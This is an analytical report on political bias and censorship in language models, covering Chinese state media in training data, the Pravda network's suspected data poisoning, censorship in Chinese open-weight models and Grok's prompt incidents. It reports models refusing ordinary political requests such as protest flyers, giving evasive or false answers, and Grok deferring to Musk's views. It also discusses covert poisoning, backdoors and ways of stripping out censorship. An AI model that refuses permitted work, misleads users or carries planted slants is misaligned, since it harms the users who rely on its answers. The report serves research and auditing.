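### One language in two scripts

Chinese and English differ in much more than censorship. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) avoids some of the other differences by comparing Chinese written in two scripts. People in mainland China mostly use Simplified characters, while Traditional characters are usual in Taiwan and Hong Kong, where there is less online censorship. The same sentence can be written in either script, but the model receives different character codes for each.

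The researchers tested seven models from the American companies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta for "censorship bias", the skew a model acquires from text that censors have altered or partly removed, or whose authors censored themselves. The prompts had the form "Tell me about" followed by a subject, such as a censored keyword or the name of a political prisoner. In one example about the Uyghurs, ChatGPT's answer in Simplified Chinese characters mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people, while its answer in Traditional characters described camps and genocide.

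Ahmed and colleagues report evidence of censorship bias in every model. They used four measures:

- how often the model refused
- how opinionated its answers were
- whether a classifier judged the answers to resemble censored text
- how closely the subjects were associated with positive and negative adjectives

A significant difference on any one of them counted as evidence. With prompts in Chinese, only GPT-4o showed it on all four.

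Some of this evidence is weak. Any significant difference in refusals counted as evidence, regardless of which script had more. Overall, the models refused more often in Traditional characters (9,835 times, against 7,850 in Simplified), which is hardly what one would expect from mainland censorship. A control test used 491 ordinary nouns that censors would have no reason to target. For Llama 3.2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every difference that counted as evidence with Chinese prompts also appeared with these nouns. The remaining evidence for those two models comes from English prompts that asked for an answer in a specific script.

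The evidence is stronger for the sensitive subjects as a group, since significant differences were much more common among them than among the nouns. The method may also understate the bias, because comparing the two scripts misses any bias they share. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted articles in Simplified characters, the slant spread to other languages and scripts, most strongly to Traditional Chinese. Ahmed and colleagues warn that they can make only limited causal claims without knowing the training data.

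### What the state and the developers intended

The Chinese government certainly meant its scripted articles to persuade, but the intended audience was human. The dates support this, since almost all of the text in CulturaX is older than the mass use of chatbots. CulturaX combines several earlier collections, and the newest with a date in its name is from January 2023, about two months after the release of ChatGPT. In Good Authority, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models, though they expect governments to try in future.

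OpenAI and Anthropic had no apparent wish to flatter the Communist Party. They needed a great deal of Chinese text, and state media is plentiful and free. The Chinese state wanted the slant in its media but wasn't thinking of models. Under the working definition, the resulting behaviour is inherited bias because nobody put it into the model on purpose, even though it has a recognisable trigger and payload. Chinese developers, who must satisfy their government's rules, may also add censorship in post-training.

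Training data can become more skewed toward government-controlled media even when nobody spreads propaganda. Li and colleagues divided the state media pages in English web crawls into those from outlets whose governments control the content and those from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The controlled share rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025. (With an older classification of the outlets, it rose from 33 to 82 percent.) They attribute the latest jump to publishers blocking web crawlers, which independent outlets did far more often than controlled ones. All state media together made up only 0.19 percent of the English pages in 2025, but the share can be much larger in languages with little text online. For Uyghur it was 17.8 percent, counting the state media of every country.

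### Text published for models to read

The Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, may be publishing with language models in mind. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to investigations cited in *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that this material was probably flooding models' training data, and called the tactic "LLM grooming".

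The evidence of intent is mostly circumstantial. The news site The Decoder reports that one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which would be a small audience for so many articles if they were meant for people. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's research group on digital disinformation, also cites the network's site maps, which help crawlers find every page. DFRLab considers the network "almost certainly intended" to shape models' answers. But ordinary publishers use site maps too, and a network like this could also be meant to fill search results or to make a claim look credible by repeating it on many sites.

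It is even less certain that the network has changed what any model learned. DFRLab found about 40,000 of its English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. DFRLab could not check whether a model had absorbed them, because the base model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. That model did reproduce an article from the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence campaign, but the model reproduced nothing from that site, so being in the archive is not enough to make a model reproduce a text.

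DFRLab also cites the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, but the crude behaviour planted in that experiment is much simpler for a model to learn than a new view of the war in Ukraine.

Most of the public argument about Pravda concerns what chatbots cite. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a citation may show only what the search returned. In March 2025 NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories from the network, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33 percent of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though they had labelled it as disinformation.

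Researchers who tested four chatbots found that 5 percent of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. Almost all the citations were in reply to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The researchers conclude that the cause is "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and that grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions.

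That inference is doubtful. A propagandist who wanted to influence models would do best on subjects nobody else covers, and could create one by inventing a story. Citations would likely cluster around obscure claims with or without a plan, so the clustering is weak evidence about intent.

A later study by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), used topics with little or no mainstream coverage and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 percent of answers. The choice of questions can explain much of the gap between 5 and 70 percent.

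In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) studied 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election from four AI search assistants. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6 percent of the time, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of those citations, and most of the rest went to overt Russian state media and institutions. The citations were most common on well-documented topics, so data voids (topics with few reliable sources) can't explain them. The rate did not rise before the election, so the researchers attribute the citations more to how the assistants choose sources than to any coordinated campaign.

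On present evidence, Pravda is a plausible attempt at data poisoning, but nobody has shown that it worked on a model's weights. An auditor can start to tell whether a slant comes from the weights or from search results by repeating the questions with web search turned off. If the slant disappears, it came from the search results, and blocking a few sites may be enough to remove it.

### When inherited bias becomes poisoning

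Waight and colleagues call the influence of state media conceptually similar to data poisoning, except that it doesn't require intent, meaning a purpose directed at models. If a propaganda office orders a thousand articles praising a leader because it expects crawlers to collect them, it is attempting to poison models. If it orders the same articles for newspaper readers, a model that learns from them has an inherited bias. Because the articles could be identical, distinguishing the two cases depends on evidence from outside the dataset, such as the order itself, a budget for influencing AI, or records of staff checking whether chatbots had picked up the message. A site that shows crawlers different text than it shows human visitors would also be strong evidence of intent to influence models.

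Text meant to influence a model poisons it only if the text survives the developer's filters and changes the model's answers. There is good evidence that Chinese state media got into training data and reasonable evidence that it affected models' answers, but no evidence that it was published to influence models. For Pravda, there is good evidence of that purpose but little evidence that its text got into training data or changed models' answers.

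The definition of data poisoning, read strictly, also covers some harmless publishing. Waight and colleagues found signs that public health agencies influence what models say about vaccine schedules. If an agency rewrote its pages so that models would learn the correct schedule, it would be adding text to change what they learn, but few people would call that an attack. This differs from a covert campaign because the information is true and the agency publishes it under its own name. Concealment also matters for the word "backdoor". If a government secretly spread text online so that models would praise the government whenever users asked about its leader, that would meet the working definition, even if the government never had access to a developer's computers.

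The developers of TildeOpen, an open language model for European languages, removed sites under EU sanctions from its training data, including the Pravda network, and filtered other Russian text by topic. *TildeOpen LLM* describes this as the first such effort its authors know of. A developer that has read this research and still trains on state media text knows what the model may learn from it. This is not poisoning if the developer only accepts the bias as a side effect, but it can no longer call the bias a surprise. If it kept the text because it wanted the slant, the behaviour would be vendor tuning. If it also hid that choice from its customers, the behaviour would be a backdoor.

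## State-mandated censorship in Chinese open-weight models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models seem to have picked up the Chinese state's views by accident. Chinese developers also train on state media, but they work under a law that restricts what their models may say about politics. Many publish their weights, and companies worldwide build products on these models. An auditor outside China may therefore find a model that won't discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and want to know whether the law caused the refusal and whether it should be called a backdoor.

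### What the law requires, and of whom

China's main law on chatbots, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, dates from mid-2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". It forbids content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the country's image, encourages separatism or undermines social stability. These categories are broad, so a company has to work out for itself which questions about, say, Tibet its model may answer and how.

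*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a system in which the government delegates censorship to companies and then checks on them. The companies must use lawful training data and prevent illegal output by screening it and retraining their models. Article 17 requires a service that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before it launches. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS).

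The CAC also audits models by asking them politically sensitive questions. After a campaign in 2025, it reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their filters. So a company can comply by changing the training data, the model or the software around it.

Article 2 leaves it unclear how the Measures apply to weights that a company publishes abroad. It covers services that generate content for the public in mainland China and exempts companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. It doesn't mention weights. If a German firm runs a downloaded model in Frankfurt for German customers, nobody in China receives a service. But the model's developer usually runs the same model in its own Chinese chatbot, and people in China can also download the weights.

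Pan and Xu write that the Measures require government approval for every model from China before its release. In *Where Censorship Lives On Chinese Open Weight AI Models*, an analysis for the Indian think tank Takshashila, Reddy (2026) reads them more narrowly, as rules about serving a model to the public. On Reddy's reading, a developer could filter its Chinese service and publish uncensored weights. It might still prefer to maintain a single version, and the duty to retrain gives it a reason to put the censorship in the weights. An auditor therefore can't predict what a downloaded model will do from the text of the law.

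### How much the models censor

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the topics from events censors had suppressed on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. Most of the models date from 2023, and Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June of that year, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest.

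To try to rule out other explanations, the researchers also asked 30 less sensitive questions, about subjects that the Chinese government lets people discuss or publicises itself. The Chinese models refused these much less often, and the gap between them and the American models narrowed. This is evidence against the explanation that Chinese models are generally weaker. It is weaker evidence against inherited bias, because decades of censorship would have removed the most training text on the most sensitive subjects.

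The comparison between languages is better evidence on that point. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, as expected if the training text mattered, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. A model whose training data never mentioned a dissident would also be more likely to get the facts wrong than to refuse to answer.

The timing is also consistent with the law causing refusals. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models, came out before the Measures took effect on 15 August 2023. But it is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could also explain the difference. They describe their study as observational and don't claim it proves that regulation is the cause.

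Naseh and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 more closely. They started with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and that the news organisation China Digital Times had archived. From these they derived 96 sensitive categories, for which they collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored, about 10,030 in English. Because of that last step, the collection can't be used to measure how often R1 censors. The check against American models was worthwhile because OpenAI's o3-mini-high had also declined about 83 percent of an earlier public collection of 1,156 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects, and a large share of those questions asked for something harmful.

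R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but for these questions it left the reasoning section empty. Its reply was a standardised statement in favour of China 97.3 percent of the time and an explicit refusal the other 2.7 percent. Web pages don't have reasoning sections, so R1 almost certainly learned this pattern in post-training, which DeepSeek controls.

DeepSeek's R1 does sometimes show its reasoning. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a Taiwanese legislator's ten-question test of views on Taiwan's sovereignty, quotes R1 reasoning that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle". R1 failed all ten questions in both Chinese and English, whereas DeepSeek's older chat model had passed five in Chinese. The quoted sentence sounds like a trainer's instruction, but a model could also produce it by imitating Chinese officials.

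The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, scores models by the average share of Communist Party talking points their answers agree with. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The Chinese-language score was similar to that of an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

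In an earlier evaluation, NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did. CAISI has since added questions, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. The Kimi figures, from December 2025, seem to be its latest on censorship. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capabilities, security and safeguards against misuse, and UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking.

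Among newer results from private testers, the widest comparison is *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), which the evaluation company Vals AI published in October. Ozerov put hundreds of open questions about China to Chinese, American and other models in five languages and scored the answers from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean". An answer counts as leaning towards China if it agrees with official positions, presents the government in a good light by Western liberal standards, or sides with government authority in general.

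The Chinese models differed widely. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and cited United Nations documentation. DeepSeek's latest model refused many political questions. Most other recent Chinese models rarely refused but often endorsed the Chinese government's position, as some models from other countries occasionally did.

The scores also changed, sometimes substantially, when Ozerov required a structured yes or no, and more of the models then reasoned about what the tester expected. The lean typically shrank when Chinese models ran inside software for coding agents. As in the study by Waight and colleagues, most models were more favourable to China in Chinese, and the difference between languages was much larger for Chinese models than for American ones. This larger difference would make sense if post-training by Chinese developers added to a bias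 that all models inherit, though Chinese developers may also train on more Chinese text.

CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports that people have downloaded Qwen, Alibaba's model family, more than 3 billion times and that Airbnb and Uber use it. According to the researchers CBS cites, Qwen doesn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong. CBS describes the model as "programmed for censorship", but its answers alone aren't enough to show intent.

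Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the German company Aleph Alpha tested six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot on 967 sensitive questions. Depending on the model, only 17 to 41 percent of the answers met Aleph Alpha's standard for balance. Asked about censorship in the United States, Qwen 3.6 began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's internet policy.

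Aleph Alpha competes with the Chinese companies, as Jarvis AI notes. "Balanced" is also a demanding standard: Mistral Small met it in 92 percent of its answers, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 70 percent. An unbalanced answer alone is therefore weak evidence of state censorship. The size of the gap is more persuasive, and so is the fact that Chinese models mostly gave balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China.

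### Censorship in the weights and in the service

Pan and Xu sent their questions through APIs, so the answers may have passed through software that the companies run around their models, and a refusal needn't come from the weights. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied this software directly in their 2026 NDSS paper, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. They argue that training can't make a model refuse reliably enough to satisfy a strictly enforced law, which leaves companies little choice but to add filters.

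Researchers tested the chatbots of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Baidu and ByteDance in March 2025. They worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 queries, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. A program typed every query into each chatbot as a human user would, in five separate tests, while the researchers intercepted the traffic between the browser and the company's server. This let them see text that the server sent but the browser never displayed.

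The chatbots blocked content when the query arrived, during the web search, and while the model was writing its answer. They were extremely consistent in blocking queries but much less so in blocking answers. Sometimes an error message replaced a nearly complete answer that had already reached the user's computer. In those cases the service suppressed what the model had written, so the same model might well answer freely on somebody else's server.

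Reddy tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai's own chat service returned a blank reply when asked whether 4 June 1989 was a massacre, a content security warning when asked whether Taiwan is a country, and a paragraph of state messaging when asked to criticize China's leaders. On two hosting services run by companies outside China, the same model answered all three questions in detail. It described the 1989 killings as a massacre and listed estimates of the death toll.

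Reddy concludes that the censorship is probably in the service and not in the weights. This is very plausible for the blank reply and the warning. The state messaging is harder to attribute, because a person or a model had to write that paragraph. A hidden system prompt might have instructed GLM-5.2 to take the government's side, or the model might have done so without one on that occasion. Reddy ran each question only once and calls the results indicative.

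A possibility between the two explanations is that a model's weights can produce answers both more and less favourable to China, and the system prompt determines which it gives. Ozerov added a system prompt that described the model as deployed inside a company in a particular country, and some models gave answers more favourable to China when that country was China than when it was the United States. A model that answers freely on a foreign server may still behave this way. An auditor with the weights can check by running the same questions with and without a system prompt that mentions China.

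Reddy extends the conclusion to Chinese open-weight models in general, which goes too far. Naseh and colleagues showed that R1's censorship persists in the downloaded model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a tool that compares the internal activity of two models and picks out features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. The researchers found a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and they designed a test with 30 neutrally worded questions to measure its effect on the answers. A filter on a company's server can't create a feature inside the model, though pretraining on state media perhaps could.

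R1 is censored both in its weights and in DeepSeek's official app. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), the app's filters interrupt or overwrite replies on subjects such as Tiananmen and Taiwan, adding to the model's own censorship. Outsiders can't tell the two apart in a closed model. A firm that pays the developer to host the model gets both, while a firm that runs downloaded weights only has to consider the censorship in the weights.

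### Refusal, evasion and false statements

A censored answer can be a plain refusal, an evasive reply or a false statement. A refusal hides the facts, but the user can tell that the subject is off limits and look elsewhere. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions, and Jarvis AI considers a refusal easier to recognise than a long answer full of political phrases.

Evasive answers leave out the most important information. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. It wrote instead that the government manages the internet according to law, to protect people's information security and cultural rights. A reader who didn't already know about the firewall wouldn't notice the omission.

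Pan and Xu also describe replies that dispute the question's premise. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. In the clearest case of falsehood, a model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology. A user who believes this is worse off than one who gets a refusal. But a single search would expose the error, whereas a user who checked the evasive answer about the internet might find nothing untrue in it.

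R1's standardised statements fit none of these types neatly. They present contested claims as settled fact, for example that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times, but in the language of a government spokesman, so most readers would recognise the source. The official view is harder to spot in answers about other countries. Jarvis AI cites examples from CEIAS in which Chinese models, asked about human rights or surveillance, stressed non-interference in internal affairs, a principle of Chinese foreign policy.

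Companies censor in different ways. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports on tests of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on roughly 30 subjects. DeepSeek refused most often, in clear terms, while Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading. The chatbots handled questions in English, French and Japanese almost the same way as questions in Mandarin, unlike Kimi K2 Thinking in CAISI's test. The results may differ because the testers used different models, or because a chatbot's filters apply in every language.

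A count of refusals would make Qwen look less censored than DeepSeek. Pan and Xu detect refusals by looking for typical phrases in replies of up to 100 characters. Because this misses long evasive answers, they measure accuracy separately. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of detecting deception and sabotage by models, uses Claude Haiku 4.5 to label answers on sensitive Chinese subjects as truthful, deceptive or refusing, and to score their deceptiveness from 0 to 100. The grader receives the question and the final answer but not the tested model's reasoning. Its label therefore describes how misleading an answer is but doesn't show whether anyone meant to mislead.

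The forms of censorship that conceal the most are also the hardest to trace to a decision. A standard refusal about Tiananmen is unlikely to arise by chance, but a false statement might. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the main facts. The American models gave such answers in 6 to 10 percent of cases, and the models from Baichuan and ChatGLM did so in 8.32 percent, within that range. Only DeepSeek, at around 22 percent, was far above it. A model that had read very little about Liu Xiaobo might have called him a Japanese scientist without being instructed to, just as models invent book titles.

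### What further training removes

The censorship in the weights would matter less if customers could easily train it away, and experiments with R1 suggest that some of it can be removed easily. *Six misconceptions about large language models* describes versions of R1 that developers fine-tuned on factual answers to questions the original suppressed. These versions refused less and kept their reasoning ability. Other developers edited or removed the weights most closely associated with censorship. They reported that the model then answered political questions without refusing and did about as well as before on standard tests.

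*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, describes an experiment that the San Francisco company CTGT reported in July 2026. CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash into a new model intended for financial work, meaning that it trained the new model on DeepSeek's outputs. It compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention China, and used AI models from four companies to evaluate the answers. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

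This result covers one pair of models, and CTGT doesn't know why the censorship failed to carry over. The new model has its own weights and may never have acquired the behaviour, so the result doesn't show that anyone removed the censorship from V4 Flash. The new model may be good enough for a customer who only wants the cheap financial skills of a Chinese model.

In *Guided Intelligence*, a study from the China Media Project research group, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models. None was completely free of what the Communist Party calls information guidance, which means shaping opinion through both what people are told and what is withheld. Developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove it. Some had released "abliterated" versions of DeepSeek's models, with the tendency to refuse disabled.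 These versions answered the questions, but the answers still contained guidance. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency funded the study, which is qualitative and reports no rates.

Both sets of findings can be true because they concern different behaviours. Refusal is a narrow behaviour that a developer can suppress without changing much else. Once the model stops refusing, it answers from what it learned about China, including text from state media and any slanted examples from post-training. Removing the refusals doesn't correct this material, and may expose users to it for the first time. Correcting it would mean teaching the model a different account of hundreds of subjects, some of which (religion, public art) a developer in Europe wouldn't think to check.

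The researchers also set different standards. The R1 experiments count as successes if refusals fall, while Colville and colleagues check whether any guidance remains. Ozerov's results are mixed by these standards, because some fine-tuned versions of Qwen lean less towards China than the original, but the original lean still appears at times.

Distillation can also pass on political bias. In Aleph Alpha's test, 17 percent of the answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the American chipmaker Nvidia, followed the Party line. Aleph Alpha suspects the cause is about 3,500 of the model's 9.3 million post-training records (less than 0.04 percent), which Nvidia had generated with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Jarvis AI rightly treats this explanation as an interpretation, since nobody has retrained the model without those records to check whether the bias disappears. If the explanation is correct,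 the difference from CTGT's result may depend on how many of the answers used for distillation were about politics.

It would also mean that the same behaviour can be classified differently in two models. A slant that DeepSeek trained into its model on purpose is vendor tuning. When Nvidia trains its own model on some of the DeepSeek model's answers for another reason and the slant carries over, it is inherited bias in Nvidia's model.

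### Whether to call it a backdoor

The censorship has several features of a backdoor. At least in R1, it almost certainly comes from DeepSeek's own post-training, and DeepSeek is very unlikely to have overlooked a refusal about Tiananmen. The trigger is the subject of the question, and the payload is the refusal or official statement. The payload serves a third party, the Chinese government, against the interests of the user who wanted an answer.

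The exact rules are also secret. Article 4 lists values and prohibitions, but the companies don't publish the subjects they restrict or the answers they prescribe. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect the reason was nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. Some users don't know they are using a Chinese model. Colville and colleagues point out that the licences of many Chinese models don't require a company to say which model its product is built on.

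The law that requires the censorship is public, and journalists have reported on R1's refusals since early 2025. Anyone can see them by asking the model about Tiananmen. The censorship has no secret key like the one in Goldwasser and colleagues' loan program, which lets one person obtain a result that nobody else can. The developer of an open-weight model can't switch the censorship on for a particular victim or prevent a customer from finding it and training it away.

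Under the working definition, the open refusals are vendor tuning that the state requires. The developer added them on purpose but hasn't hidden them from anyone who asks the question. R1's standardised statements belong in the same category because they are easy to recognise. Some products don't disclose that they contain a Chinese model, which is a serious failing, but the product company is concealing this, not the model's developer.

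Evasive and false answers are harder to classify because they hide information from the people who rely on them. A developer that deliberately trained its model to leave out the Great Firewall, without telling customers, would come close to planting a backdoor. The legal requirement to censor wouldn't excuse this, since a customer who knows that China censors its models still can't tell which answers are incomplete. But evidence of purpose is missing. The same omission could come from state media in the training data, and the published tests can't distinguish the two causes. Training examples that reward the omission, or an internal instruction to produce such examples, could show that it was deliberate.

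American officials also worry about a different kind of backdoor, one that would secretly send users' information elsewhere. Albergotti writes that nobody has produced solid evidence of this. The censorship shows that a Chinese developer will alter its model to satisfy the government, and an auditor may reasonably take that into account. But it is weak evidence of secret sabotage, because the developers censored their models under a published law and in a way that any user can discover.

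## Company policies on tone and topics, and the Grok incidents

Western companies also make their models treat some subjects differently, usually by choice and without a censorship law like China's. They announce some of these policies, but users discover others only by noticing odd answers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has repeatedly had to explain why its chatbot Grok gave Musk or his political views special treatment. Twice it blamed an unauthorized change. If that is true, users face a further difficulty, because an employee's unapproved edit can produce exactly the same answers as a company policy.

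### Policies that companies publish

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, programs that check requests for certain subjects. They can pass requests about cybersecurity, or biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing and risks, lists the subjects. It also discloses that Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version without these safeguards that only vetted partners can use. So customers know which subjects the policy covers and when it applies. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announces a similar arrangement for those versions and tells organisations how to apply for the less restricted one.

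A company can also weaken a model in training, for example by leaving material on a dangerous subject out of the data. This makes sense for an open-weight model, because a filter on the company's own servers wouldn't restrict people who run the model elsewhere. But it is harder to notice than a filter. If the new model is still better at the subject than its predecessor, an outsider comparing the two has no reason to suspect the company held anything back, unless the company says so.

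Policies on political tone are harder to describe than a list of restricted subjects. Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "even-handed", and its system card for Fable 5 has sections on political bias and on elections. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Claude scored 94 percent on the company's own test of even-handedness. Users can learn from such a score what the company is aiming for and how well the model met that aim on one set of questions, but they can't work out how the model will treat a particular politician.

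Osmonbekov also describes a test by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. The Board asked ten commercial models, most of them American, for material criticising political leaders. The models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, such as China and Thailand, and 14 percent of requests about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer against Xi Jinping and all five against Thailand's king, but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material.

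When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning usually mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch, even though the Board ran the tests from Australia, where Thai law doesn't apply. A company might have told its model to respect local law everywhere, or the model might have learned a general rule against helping with crimes and, as a side effect of training, applied it too widely. Llama 4 Maverick refused every flyer against Xi but none against Turkey's president, although Turkey was also on the restrictive list, so a simple rule about local law doesn't explain its answers. Meta declined to comment, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't respond to Osmonbekov's magazine, Fortune.

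### Two edits that xAI disowned

In February 2025, a user of X, Elon Musk's social network, posted screenshots of Grok 3's system prompt. According to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*, the prompt told Grok to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This instruction restricted which search results Grok could use without changing the model's weights. If someone asked Grok who spread misinformation on X, its answer would therefore be based on sources that didn't accuse either man of doing so.

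Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports xAI's explanation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", thinking it would help. He said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out. Babuschkin took the episode as a sign that "the system is working as it should", because xAI lets users read Grok's prompt.

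Removing the line may not have brought back the earlier answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also steering Grok in other ways, such as by fine-tuning it. A routine update or different search results could also have softened the answers. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for more transparency about these other controls.

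On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up the far-right conspiracy theory of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player. New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document the replies. xAI soon announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt early that day. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* quotes the company as saying that the change made Grok "provide a specific response on a political topic".

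If so, the edit seems not to have worked as intended, since the response appeared in conversations about unrelated topics. The edit may also have affected what Grok said about the Holocaust. The next day, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed, which it attributed to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggests that the edited prompt had told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts in general. But it illustrates this with a version of the prompt that Grok supplied, and a model can misquote or invent its instructions.

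According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented". The company restored the old prompt and promised stricter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Engadget notes that xAI didn't say what happened to the staff responsible.

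SpaceDaily reports that Grok wrote to one user that its "creators at xAI" had instructed it to address the topic. This reply is equally consistent with a company policy and with xAI's statement. At most, a model has access to its system prompt, which doesn't show who wrote each line or whether anyone approved it, so the model may well attribute all of its instructions to the company.

### Favouring Musk without an instruction

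In early July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. Users complained that Grok tilted to the right (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). Like the employee's line in February, this instruction made Grok discount certain sources, but this time the company made the change.

The next problem appeared without any such instruction. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on the first attempt. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, asked Grok to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and Grok searched X for Musk's posts about Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza.

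xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quotes, is that Grok reasoned its way there. Asked what it thought, the model concluded that an AI has no opinions, but that it was made by xAI and should align itself with the company, so it looked up what xAI or Musk had said. The company responded by changing the prompt. The new version, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), told Grok to rely on its own "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

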